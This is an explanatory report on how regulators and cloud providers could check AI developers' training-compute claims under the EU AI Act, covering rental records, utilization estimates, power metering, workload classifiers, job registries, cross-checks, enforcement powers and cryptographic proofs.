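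A default utilization figure is reasonable for a limit on sales. If the same figure is applied to every customer, a limit in FLOP is effectively a limit on accelerator-hours, which the provider knows. The rule can therefore work even if the figure is wrong for most customers.

A default is only an estimate when used as evidence about one developer's run. If the regulator chose 35%, the invented developer would appear to have used at least 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP for its model, six times what it reported. If its chips had averaged 15%, that minimum would be wrong, and the calculation would not reveal the error. A default low enough to be safe for nearly every developer, such as 5%, would put the total below the limit on other work, so it would give no minimum.

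Comparing the reported compute with billed hours can expose jobs that are missing from the provider's logs, but it can't set a minimum because it doesn't test how hard the chips worked. If the provider calculated the compute from the billed hours, the two will agree automatically.

### Measuring the operations

Measurements from the rented chips avoid these assumptions. Heim and colleagues call the resulting total an "empirical compute budget". One way to calculate it is to multiply the peak capacity of each chip's cores by how busy they were and for how long, then add the results across chips.

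Estimating operations from the time cores register as busy can give too high a number, because a core may register as busy while it waits for data. An overestimate can make a minimum false, although it is still safe to use for a ceiling. Counters that record the instructions a chip executed are better evidence, but an analyst still has to convert instructions into operations, because one instruction may perform a single addition while another multiplies a whole block of numbers.

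The provider can also measure how much data moved between a chip and its memory. Heim and colleagues say this can inform an estimate of the operations, but the number of operations per byte depends on the job. When a language model writes an answer, each parameter takes two bytes in 16-bit format and contributes two operations to each new token. With one answer at a time, that is about one operation per byte. If the chip works on 100 answers together, it can use each parameter 100 times before fetching the next, so it does about 100 times as many operations for the same traffic. A minimum based on memory traffic alone would have to assume the lowest ratio of operations to bytes.

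Even a perfect count of the chips' operations gives only an upper bound for a single run, because the chips may also have done other work. If the counters recorded exactly 3.56 × 10^25 FLOP, the maximum for the reported run would fall from 1.78 × 10^26 to 3.56 × 10^25 FLOP, but the minimum would still be zero. If the analyst also knew that other work used at most 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the same count would put the run's compute on those chips between 1.56 × 10^25 and 3.56 × 10^25 FLOP.

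### Why power isn't enough

Power meters are attractive because an inspector can install them outside the chips, where the developer's software can't change the readings. Every operation uses energy, so total energy should say something about total operations. In simple terms,

power = energy per operation × operations per second + other power

The other power includes what a chip draws when idle. Suppose a meter shows an average of 400 watts per chip, 100 of which the chip would draw even without performing any operations. If each operation uses one trillionth of a joule, the chip performs 3 × 10^14 operations per second, about 30% of an H100's 16-bit peak. If each uses twice as much energy, the figure is 15%. Only the 30% figure would contradict the invented developer's claim.

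The energy per operation varies for several reasons. Longer number formats need more circuitry, and some values make more of the circuits switch than others. Chips often need a higher voltage to run faster, and the energy per switch rises with the square of the voltage, so 10% more voltage means about 21% more energy. Moving data to and from memory uses energy without adding operations. Cooling also matters. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

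They think it may be possible to model the relationship between the readings and the number of operations accurately for a given job on a given chip. However, the same readings might fit one number of operations if the chip was training a model and another if it was answering queries. The inspector would then need other evidence to choose between the possible totals.

A developer could use that freedom to hide work. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server could have done 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another could have done 200 of job A or 100 of job B. The developer declares that the first server did job A and the second did job B, for 100 operations each, when the first really did 200 of job B and the second 200 of job A. To prevent this, the inspector could reject any explanation in which swapping the jobs between servers would have produced more of both.

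*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computation an operator who is trying to deceive an inspector could hide without the power record revealing it. In the worst case, based on measurements of Nvidia A100s, that amount was more than the machine's entire capacity in the declared number format, because hidden work may use a faster format. When the inspector had much more information and could re-run the declared work, the amount fell to about 6% of capacity.

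The calculation assumes that the declared work took place, because a power meter can't confirm it. To set a true minimum, an analyst would need to know the most energy an operation could plausibly have used. That figure can be very high if the chip uses most of its energy to move data, so even a large electricity bill may imply few operations.

### Limiting the other work

The best way to put an upper bound on the compute used for other work is to account for all of that work. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which a data centre's operator records every job in enough detail to repeat it. For a training run, that includes saved copies of the weights, the data, the settings and the random seed. An inspector then re-runs short segments in a data centre that both sides trust and checks that the results match. Finally, the operator argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for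 a forbidden training run.

That argument sets only a maximum on the run's compute. If the invented developer could show that other jobs occupied 45 million of its 50 million hours, the remaining 5 million could have supplied at most 1.78 × 10^25 FLOP at 16-bit precision. This limits how much compute the developer could be hiding, but it doesn't show that the run used any particular amount.

The registry can set a minimum only if it shows that the other jobs weren't larger than O. A developer that understated its model has a reason to exaggerate its experiments, since every operation it assigns to them is one fewer for the run. Re-running samples of the jobs makes exaggeration harder. The list also has to be complete. If the developer trained a second model without listing it, the analyst would wrongly attribute that model's operations to the reported run. A gap in the accounts would therefore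 be good evidence that some work was undeclared, but not that the developer's claim about this model was false.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out three ways to compare what the chips did with what the developer declared. Baker and colleagues designed them for international agreements, but they also apply to rented chips:

- Count the hours in which the chips were active and calculate how many the declared jobs needed. This means dividing the declared operations by the chip's peak per hour times an assumed MFU.
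- Estimate the operations that the chips performed and compare them with the declared operations, after adding an allowance for recomputation.
- Compare each chip's pattern of power use or network traffic with the pattern that a verified job should produce. The inspector counts the hours that match, without having to assume an MFU.

The third method depends on recognizing types of work from outside the chips. The inspector could learn the expected pattern by running the job on similar hardware, or the developer could calculate it. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to condense a job into fewer hours while preserving its pattern, and recommend research into whether this would work.

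All three methods require someone to check the declared operations. An inspector can calculate them from the model, data and code, or re-run part of the job and measure it. Simulations and other work unrelated to AI need separate checks. One option is to move this work to other kinds of chip so that it doesn't complicate the accounts.

Two other proposals aim to make the list of jobs complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes recording all the traffic into and out of a data centre as hashes, short codes calculated from the data. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs produce the same traffic. If it matches, the inspector can conclude that there were no undeclared jobs.

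*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. The processor would issue a signed receipt for the operations that went into each result. Adding up the receipts for a finished model would give its training compute directly. A developer could also prove that it hadn't trained a larger model by showing that its jobs and idle chips together account for the data centre's full capacity. The processors would confirm which chips were idle. The proposal would need new hardware, and several technical problems remain, including how to avoid counting the same operations twice. It can't help with rentals that have already ended.

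### When honest developers can't account for their chips

To avoid missing hidden work, an inspector using the hours method would assume that the declared jobs ran very efficiently, so that fewer hours could be attributed to them. Baker and colleagues warn that an honest developer may then be unable to account for all its chips.

Suppose the invented developer's claim is true and its other work used exactly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 2.7 × 10^25. If its chips averaged just over 15% of peak, the total took all 50 million hours. An inspector who assumed 50% would calculate that it needed only 15 million. The other 35 million hours would seem enough for another 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the developer had hidden nothing.

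Counting operations instead of hours can cause a similar false alarm. If the developer recomputed all its activations, its chips performed 3.6 × 10^25 operations. An inspector who made no allowance for recomputation would find 9 × 10^24 unexplained operations beyond those the developer reported for the model. An allowance of one third of the reported figure would account for them.

For the hours method, Baker and colleagues suggest using the best MFU the developer could achieve in practice, rather than a much higher theoretical figure. Inspectors could estimate this MFU from data on similar jobs or by modelling the job, but their estimate might still be far off. They could also help the developer reach the assumed MFU, perhaps with compensation. This could mean sharing valuable technology with a rival, although Baker and colleagues think the possible gains are limited because training runs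 commonly achieve around 50% MFU already. Many figures published since then are much lower, so some developers would need a lot of help.

For the operations method, the rules could limit how much recomputation a developer does. Banning it entirely would make training substantially less efficient. Recomputation is less of a problem when a model is answering queries, because that work doesn't normally involve it.

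Most of these remedies require an agreement before training starts. After the rental ends, a developer can't raise its utilization or stop recomputing activations, so an inspector has to rely on whatever measurements and job records the provider and developer kept.

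## Can the dates and size of a rental tie it to one training run?

Records of the dates often remain after a rental ends. The provider's bills record when the customer had each group of chips, and Erben and colleagues note that the AI Act requires developers to document a model's training time. If a developer says a run lasted from 1 March to 29 May, and the bills list a large cluster for exactly those 90 days, the analyst has some reason to think the run used most of that cluster's hours.

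A match like this raises the lowest plausible value of a, the run share in C = K × a × u, for one block of hours. It doesn't narrow the estimate of utilization, u, because a cluster can work on a single run for three months and still average 10% of its peak. It also doesn't show how the cluster was used outside that block.

### A strong match

The rental that best matches a single training run is one large cluster, with fast links between all its computers, held without interruption from the run's stated start to its end. Heim and colleagues think a customer who requests tens of thousands of accelerators on a high-bandwidth network is much more likely than other customers to be planning large-scale training. The network matters because the accelerators in a run constantly exchange results. If the provider's network layout shows that two groups of computers couldn't communicate, they can't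 have worked on the same parallel job.

A rental's size is less distinctive for training runs near the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. About 4,300 H100s at 30% utilization would reach that threshold in 90 days, so an analyst who looked only at clusters of tens of thousands of chips would miss such a run.

Trinity Large, a model from the American start-up Arcee AI, shows what a match might look like. The Decoder reports that the company trained the base model on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips over 33 days, or about 1.6 million accelerator-hours. *Trinity-Large-Preview*, the model's documentation page, gives 17 trillion training tokens and names Prime Intellect as the compute partner. About 13 billion parameters are active for each token, so the formula based on the model's size gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is roughly 10% of the 16-bit ceiling for those hours, using the peak that Reflection AI gives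 for the closely related GB300. A bill for 2,048 B300s over those 33 days would fit this account well.

The cost would be a poor guide to the hours. The Decoder gives a figure of roughly $20 million, which comes to more than $12 per chip-hour if all of it paid for that block. According to Lockwood's notes on the release, the sum covered four models over six months, as well as salaries, data and storage. An analyst who assumed $3 per chip-hour and assigned all the money to one run would overestimate its hours by a factor of four.

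### What the analyst has to assume

Even when the dates match exactly, the run share is high only if three assumptions hold:

- **No other job used the cluster.** The developer could have run experiments on spare computers, or answered users' queries while training was paused.
- **The stated dates are right.** They come from the developer, and a developer that understates its compute can also shorten the dates.
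- **The block trained this model.** The block could belong to an unreleased model, while the reported one trained somewhere else. Denain and Wu also mention models that a company may train and serve directly to customers without a public release.

The invented developer that reported 7 × 10^24 FLOP shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose 17.3 million of its 50 million GPU-hours came from 8,000 H100s that it rented on one network for the 90 days of the run. At 16-bit precision, those GPUs could perform at most 6.15 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. Suppose also that reliable measurements show they were running jobs for at least 95% of those hours, at 20% to 45% utilization after deducting recomputation.

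| Use of the block | Run share | Compute for the run on these chips (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0% to 100% | 0 to 27.7 |
| This run only | 95% to 100% | 11.7 to 27.7 |
| Other jobs took up to half the busy hours | 47.5% to 100% | 5.8 to 27.7 |
| Other jobs took exactly half the busy hours | 47.5% to 50% | 5.8 to 13.8 |

If the block served only this run, the run used at least 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than the 9.1 × 10^24 allowed under the Commission's 30% margin, so the claim is false. If other jobs may have taken half the busy hours, the minimum drops to 5.8 × 10^24 and the claim could be true. To contradict the claim, the analyst has to show that the run used at least 74% of the block's hours.

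A mistake about the dates can matter just as much. If the run lasted only 60 of the 90 days, its minimum compute is about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, even if nothing else used the chips on those days.

The utilization measurements are essential. At 1% utilization, which Baker and colleagues consider possible for some kinds of work, the minimum for a block that served only this run would be 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the reported figure.

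The upper end of each range covers only these chips, so any training done elsewhere would come on top.

### How distinctive is a 90-day block?

Epoch AI has collected the training times of notable AI models, with the latest entry from July 2025. The six models in its table that used at least 10^25 FLOP each took about three months to train.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|
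| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |

A 90-day block therefore looks like a run above the European threshold, but it could also be for a smaller one. The seven models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP took from 14 days (Meta's Movie Gen Video) to 180 days (Falcon-180B) to train. The length of a run is also a poor guide to how much compute it used. Grok 3 used about 32 times as much compute as Mistral Large but trained for two weeks less.

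An ordinary rental contract can last as long as a training run. Three calendar months last between 89 and 92 days, so a company that rented a cluster for a quarter to answer users' queries would have a bill similar to one for a training run of about that length. Matching the exact start and end dates is stronger evidence than matching the length, especially if the dates don't fall at the beginning or end of a month. But if a developer rents the same cluster all year, its bills don't show when a training run began or ended.

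An analyst can't safely rule out a match just because the rented block lasted a year, since the upper limit on the length of a training run is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training times for leading language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, with a 90% range of about 6 to 14 months, because a developer that waits can start later with better chips and methods. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* argues that the lengths of past runs don't support the model behind this limit.

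### Runs that don't fit one block

A large run may not match any single block of rented chips. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Google and OpenAI trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters. Epoch AI also believes that developers can, with some engineering work, add new chips mid-run. The number of chips on the bill could then change several times during the run.

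Continuous training causes a bigger problem. Erben and colleagues expect that some developers may move from separate runs to updating a model continuously. The model's training compute would then accumulate without a clear start or end date.

Repeated post-training has a similar effect. Developers can improve an existing model with more reinforcement learning or synthetic data, often with less preparation because they don't have to design a new architecture. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model, then gives it eight updates of 10^24 FLOP each. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold, but the largest block is only 3 × 10^24. Rental records from the dates of the latest update would cover only a small part of the compute that counts toward the threshold.

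The rental hours on a shared research cluster may match those reported for a training run even if the share used for that run is unknown. Researchers can test ideas for the next model on some of the computers while the current one trains on the rest. Final runs account for a minority of research spending at the companies Denain and Wu studied, so an analyst has little reason to assume that a shared cluster's hours went to the reported model.

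### Telling training from other work

Providers may be able to fill in some of this information by recognizing the type of work from outside. Heim and colleagues call this workload classification. They suggest first separating AI from other work, such as scientific simulations, and then distinguishing the stages of a model's life: design, training, enhancement and deployment. In 2024 they expected the largest training runs to have several recognizable features:

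- tens of thousands of accelerators working together;
- fairly constant utilization over time;
- regular patterns of traffic between chips, depending on how the developer divided the work;
- little traffic to or from the internet.

Inference, which means using a finished model to answer queries, requires more communication with the outside world than training does if the users are external. Its load also tends to rise and fall with user demand.

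Training can also produce a rhythm in a cluster's power use. *EasyRider* (2026) explains that the chips in a large run work in lockstep. Every few seconds, when they finish a step and exchange results, the cluster may lose 80–95% of its load within a fraction of a second. Ordinary cloud services run millions of small jobs at different times, so their total power use changes slowly. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief spike during the exchange instead of a drop, but it also expects a regular rhythm. If one job runs on several campuses, the same rhythm should appear at all of them, which could help an analyst link separate rentals to one run.

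A cluster whose power use lacks this rhythm may still be training a model. Swings in power use can damage equipment and destabilize the electricity grid, so operators have reason to remove them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that eliminated the swings during training on a large cluster by drawing extra power when needed.

Reinforcement learning makes the division between training and inference less useful, because the model must write answers before it can learn from them. *QUEST* (2026) describes a run on 32 H100s in which 16 chips updated the model and 16 generated text. The best split depends on the software. In a test on eight chips, *AREAL-DTA* (2026) ran fastest with five chips generating text and three training, while the system it was compared with ran fastest with two generating and six training. A classifier that judged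 each chip separately could label most of Beam's reinforcement learning as inference, even though the European rule presumably counts it.

### The 95% figure

Heim and colleagues cite a classifier with a reported accuracy of 95% across ten model architectures. Its data came from the MIT SuperCloud, a research computing centre. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes 3,430 labelled jobs on computers with two Nvidia V100s each. Seven sensor readings from each chip covered its activity, memory, temperature and power. The ten architectures, with 26 variants in all, included image models such as U-Net and language models such as BERT.

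Tang and colleagues gave their classifiers about one minute of data from each job. The best result was 93%, using a minute from the middle of the job. The same method reached only 82% with the first minute, possibly because loading data looks much the same for every model.

Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, used readings from the whole job instead. They divided each chip's record into 100 or 1,000 periods and calculated the average or variation for each period. This raised accuracy to at least 95%.

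These classifiers identified which neural network was running. All the labelled jobs were training jobs, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how well a provider can tell training from inference. It also doesn't help much in telling a developer's reported model from an unreleased one, because the two may share almost the same design and their training could look alike.

The test may also have been easier than it appears. Weiss and colleagues had 19,481 chip records from the 3,430 jobs, because many jobs used several chips. They appear to have split the records at random without keeping each job's records together, so the classifier could have been trained on one chip's record and tested on another from the same job.

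Heim and colleagues give three reasons why such results may not apply to the largest commercial clusters. Researchers mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. The experiments also covered few types and sizes of hardware. Finally, even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers collect labelled examples on each hardware configuration they offer for large-scale training.

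### A newer classifier

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, addresses the more relevant problem of separating training from other work. Once a second, its classifier reads nine counters built into Nvidia chips: processor and memory activity, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data moving into and out of the chip. It doesn't need the customer's code, model weights or training data.

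Reading these counters doesn't noticeably slow the job, but more detailed monitoring can slow it a lot. Rahman and Tajdari cite a method that adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time because it relies on a debugging tool.

The classifier had a reported accuracy of 98.2% in tests on nine chip models from four generations. That figure covers the whole collection of workloads, including disguised ones, so it isn't the accuracy for cooperative operators alone. How reliably a classifier can detect training by an uncooperative operator is a separate question.

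Testing different chips addresses part of Heim and colleagues' concern about hardware, but it doesn't show whether the results apply to runs on thousands of chips. The recent paper *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, also from ICML, tries to detect training from the power readings of only a single chip.

### What a 5% error rate means

Suppose 1,000 customers with large rentals say they aren't training a model, and ten of them are lying. A classifier that misses 5% of liars and wrongly flags 5% of honest customers would flag, on average, 9.5 of the liars and 49.5 of the 990 honest customers, so only about 16% of its flags would be correct. The table shows how this result changes with the number of hidden runs, and includes an error rate of 1.8%, which corresponds to 98.2% accuracy if the two error rates are equal.

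| Hidden runs per 1,000 rentals | Correct flags at 5% error | At 1.8% error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 86% |
| 10 | 16% | 36% |
| 1 | 2% | 5% |

A provider could take many readings from each rental. That would help if the classifier's errors were random, because the correct readings would outnumber the few wrong ones. It wouldn't help if the classifier consistently mistook another kind of work for training. This might happen with prefill, the step in which a model processes a user's prompt before answering, because prefill, like pre-training, processes many tokens at once. A customer whose chips mainly processed long documents could then trigger the same false alarm every day of the rental.

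## What can a regulator do with a mismatch that proves nothing by itself?

A mismatch can justify asking the developer questions even when it is far too weak to support a finding of fault. In the invented example, even the larger rental raised the probability of underreporting to only about 24%. Asking every developer in that position for its records would take some staff time at the innocent ones, but it could supply evidence that invoices lack.

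A failed technical check doesn't show whether the cause was a malfunction or an attempt to cheat, as Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Treating every anomaly as cheating will ruin the arrangement through false alarms, but cheating becomes safer if inspectors always accept "malfunction" as an answer. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends with a finding of either error or malice. For a rental, a regulator could first ask how many hours the run took, then request the job logs, and only then seek measurements from the provider.

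### Documents that could contradict the claim

In the opening example, the provider billed 10 million H100-hours and the developer reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the developer explains that the run took 12 million H100-hours at 21% utilization. Those figures give 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is only a quarter of the ceiling. But the provider billed 10 million hours for all of the developer's work, so the run can't have taken 12 million on that provider's chips.

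Something in this account is wrong or missing, but not necessarily the compute figure. The extra two million hours could have come from a second provider or from chips the developer owns, which would mean the ceiling was too low. The developer may also have miscounted. If the run took at most 10 million hours and the 21% figure is right, it used no more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the developer reported.

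Project-level job logs are more likely to expose underreporting. The software that assigns work to a cluster typically records which chips each job used and when. If the run's jobs add up to 9 million chip-hours, and measured utilization is 40% after deducting recomputation, the run used 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the 1.17 × 10^25 that the Commission's 30% margin allows, so the claim is false. But the developer usually chooses the project names and could have labelled part of the run as an experiment, so the regulator also needs the logs for the other jobs.

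Erben and colleagues think logs for each chip would be unwieldy for a cluster of 100,000 chips. They suggest regulators accept averages for the number of chips taking part, their utilization and the running time. A regulator could use these averages to repeat the developer's calculation but not to find a job the developer left out, so a regulator with a specific doubt would still need the detailed logs.

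The model's size and training data allow a check that doesn't rely on the rental records. Suppose the developer's files describe a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, with 120 billion parameters (P) and 18 trillion training tokens (D). The formula 6 × P × D then gives about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the claimed 9 × 10^24 is too low however the developer used its chips. The formula is accurate enough for this purpose. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare its result, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

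Two details can make the comparison wrong. If the model is a mixture of experts with 20 billion active parameters, training on the same tokens takes only 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. And D is the number of tokens processed, which is larger than the data set if the developer trained on some of the data more than once.

Energy use offers a rougher check on the hours. Suppose each H100 draws one kilowatt, including its share of the server and the cooling. The 6.3 million hours in the honest version of the example would use 6.3 gigawatt-hours. If the developer's files give 9 gigawatt-hours for training, the run seems to have taken 9 million hours, which at 40% utilization again means 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP. But if each chip really drew 1.4 kilowatts, 9 gigawatt-hours fits about 6.4 million hours, and the contradiction disappears. The check also fails if the developer estimated its energy use from its hours,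 because the two figures would agree even if the hours were wrong.

### The concordance test

Erben and colleagues propose using these comparisons as a test. The developer would estimate its compute twice, once from the hardware and once from the model's number of parameters and training tokens, and the regulator would check whether the results agree. The regulator could also add its own estimate, for example from energy use. The more methods the regulator compares, the harder it is for the developer to underreport compute without creating an inconsistency.

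Estimates made in good faith don't agree exactly. The study cites earlier work in which the two methods differed by up to a factor of two, partly because researchers had to guess some of the inputs. In a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's data, the typical difference was a factor of about 1.4. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. They would do the same with estimates that don't match other information the developer has disclosed.

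The study doesn't explain what a gap between a factor of two and a factor of ten would mean, and many cases that matter would fall in that range. If a developer reports 7 × 10^24 FLOP from its hardware but the model's size implies 2 × 10^25, the gap is a factor of 2.9, which is too large to dismiss but well short of ten. The regulator can then follow the study's suggestion for further checks and ask the developer to justify each estimate and disclose the numbers behind it.

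The study would also combine the two estimates by taking their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower one. For estimates of 7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10^24, below the European threshold, while the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, above it. This choice would benefit a developer near the threshold, even though both estimates might have been made honestly.

A consistent lie, like the halved figures imagined for DeepSeek-V3, would pass the test. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing documents can't detect this kind of fraud. An invoice for a shared cluster won't help either, because it can only show that the stated hours are too high. If the developer in the opening example cut its stated hours from 6.3 million to 3.15 million, the new figure would still fit easily within the 10 million hours that the provider billed.

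The European Commission didn't adopt the requirement for two estimates, but it expects developers to document their method, assumptions and the uncertainty. To apply the test, the Commission would usually have to ask for a second estimate or calculate it from the developer's documents.

### What the EU can demand

The AI Act already requires developers to produce most of the necessary figures. The table lists the provisions that matter most in a dispute about compute.

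| Provision | Duty or power | Use in a dispute about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52(1) | The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and includes supporting information | None if the developer says it stayed below |
| Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI | The developer documents the model's design, training compute, training time, and known or estimated energy use | Supplies most of the figures for the cross-checks |
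| Article 91 | The Commission requests these documents and any further information it needs | Allows follow-up questions about the gap |
| Article 92 | The Commission evaluates the model | Tests what the model can do, not how much compute it took |
| Article 101 | The Commission imposes fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Gives the developer a reason to answer truthfully |

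A request under Article 91 also exposes a developer to a further penalty if it repeats a false figure in its reply. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its purpose and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The European Commission says that developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty under certain conditions, unless the model has systemic risk. An open-source developer that understates a model's compute could therefore also escape the duty to keep the documents that would show the understatement. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, so some of that documentation may not exist yet.

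If the documents don't settle the matter, Erben and colleagues suggest estimating compute from the model's performance, since models trained with more compute tend to do better on tests. This could help a regulator choose which models to examine, but it can't establish how much compute a model used. DeepSeek-V3 did much better than Llama 3 70B with about half the compute, so a regulator who compared the two would have wrongly suspected DeepSeek of underreporting. The Commission may not need the exact figure, because it can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities.

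The information requests go to developers, but cloud providers hold much of the independent evidence. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so forcing providers to hand over their data would mean applying EU law abroad or getting help from other governments. They suggest that developers voluntarily ask their providers for data that supports their claims, which the providers would not have to supply. An honest developer with a suspiciously large rental would have good reason to do this, but a dishonest one could decline or submit records from only one of its providers. The regulator would therefore still have to ask whether the records were complete.

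A developer may also answer that the unexplained hours went to a model it hasn't released. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the AI Act doesn't cover models still being tested. A Commission official told the site that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing unless the model gets out and affects the EU market. So it's unclear how much the Commission could demand to know about such a model, even if the model's records would explain the gap.

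### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand technical documentation, run evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The first formal requests for information went out later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training content. Punto Informatico connects the requests sent to Anthropic and OpenAI with incidents caused by their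 AI agents, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also says the two companies were asked about safety incidents.

None of these accounts mentions a disputed compute figure. The closest is the conclusion by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, that the AI Office expects developers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. The best-known challenge to a developer's figures is still the argument over DeepSeek, which outside analysts led without a regulator's power to obtain documents.

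Insiders could give the AI Office evidence the developer has withheld. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for engineers, contractors and others with professional links to developers. An engineer could use it to report that a run's job logs don't match the figures the company filed. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's developer through a separate channel. The public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55.

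A regulator that finds fault need not impose a large fine. Edwin Weijdema of the data-protection company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects orders to correct problems to outnumber major fines in the first year. Such an order could require a developer that had understated its compute to notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

### Inferring income from inputs

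Tax authorities have a similar problem when they know what a business bought but not what it earned. The US Internal Revenue Service describes a "unit and volume" method in its Internal Revenue Manual. An examiner works out how many units a business sold and multiplies by the price. Suppose a laundromat's water bill shows 1.2 million gallons and each wash takes 30 gallons. The machines did about 40,000 washes, which would have brought in $120,000 at $3 each. An owner who reported $60,000 would need to explain the difference.

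The method works best for businesses with few products and steady prices. Chip-hours don't convert into FLOP at a comparably steady rate, because utilization varies so much. An invoice for reserved chips also resembles the laundromat's rent more than its water bill, because the customer owes it even if the chips are never used. Measurements of chip activity are closer to the water bill, though they don't identify which model the work was for.

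The US Supreme Court considered another indirect method in *Holland v. United States* (1954). The government compared the growth in a couple's wealth with their reported income. The Hollands had started with about $19,000. Over three years they reported about $31,000 of taxable income, while their apparent wealth grew by about $113,000. They said the difference came from cash they had saved long before.

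The Court upheld their conviction. The government had shown that the couple lived in hardship during the years when they supposedly had the cash, and had even lost their furniture over a debt of less than $100. But the Court warned that the method was dangerous for innocent people and set conditions on its use. The government had to establish the couple's starting wealth with reasonable certainty and, in that case, point to a likely source of the unreported income. It also had to investigate any reasonable explanation the taxpayer gave that could be checked and, if true, would show innocence. If the taxpayer gave none, the government didn't have to rule out every conceivable explanation.

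The last condition would be a sensible rule for compute. If a developer says it used 20 million chip-hours to answer users' queries, the regulator should check the traffic records before treating those hours as hidden training. If it says it used a second provider, the regulator should ask for those invoices. But a developer that offers no explanation shouldn't be able to defeat a well-documented case by saying that some unnamed project might have used the chips.

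The comparison fails in a way that favours developers. The Hollands' wealth had actually grown, and the money must have come from somewhere. The compute ceiling is only what the chips could have done, so the gap beneath it may correspond to no computation. Treating that gap as proof would be like convicting a couple because of what they could have earned by working every hour of the year.

Even when operations have been measured, the regulator has to show which model they belonged to, because the European threshold applies to each model separately. A tax investigator who finds unreported wages usually doesn't have to decide which job they came from before adding them to the total. The legal setting also differs, because *Holland* was an American criminal case that required proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it doesn't bind the Commission or the European courts.

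### Proving the claim directly

Some researchers want developers to prove how much compute they used, so that regulators don't have to infer it. One approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A developer might prove that a run stayed below 10^25 FLOP without disclosing the model's design or data.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to do this for the pre-training of dense models:

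1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its training procedure, its data and the model's initial weights, along with a maximum number of FLOP. The hashes fix these choices without disclosing them.
2. During training, the developer's chips add hashes of intermediate results to the record. A device between the computers separately records hashes of their traffic, so that the developer can't invent a record of work that never took place.
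3. An auditor chooses steps at random. The developer repeats them on its own chips and proves that the results match the published hashes.
4. The proofs carry a running total of the FLOP, which can't exceed the maximum the developer committed to.

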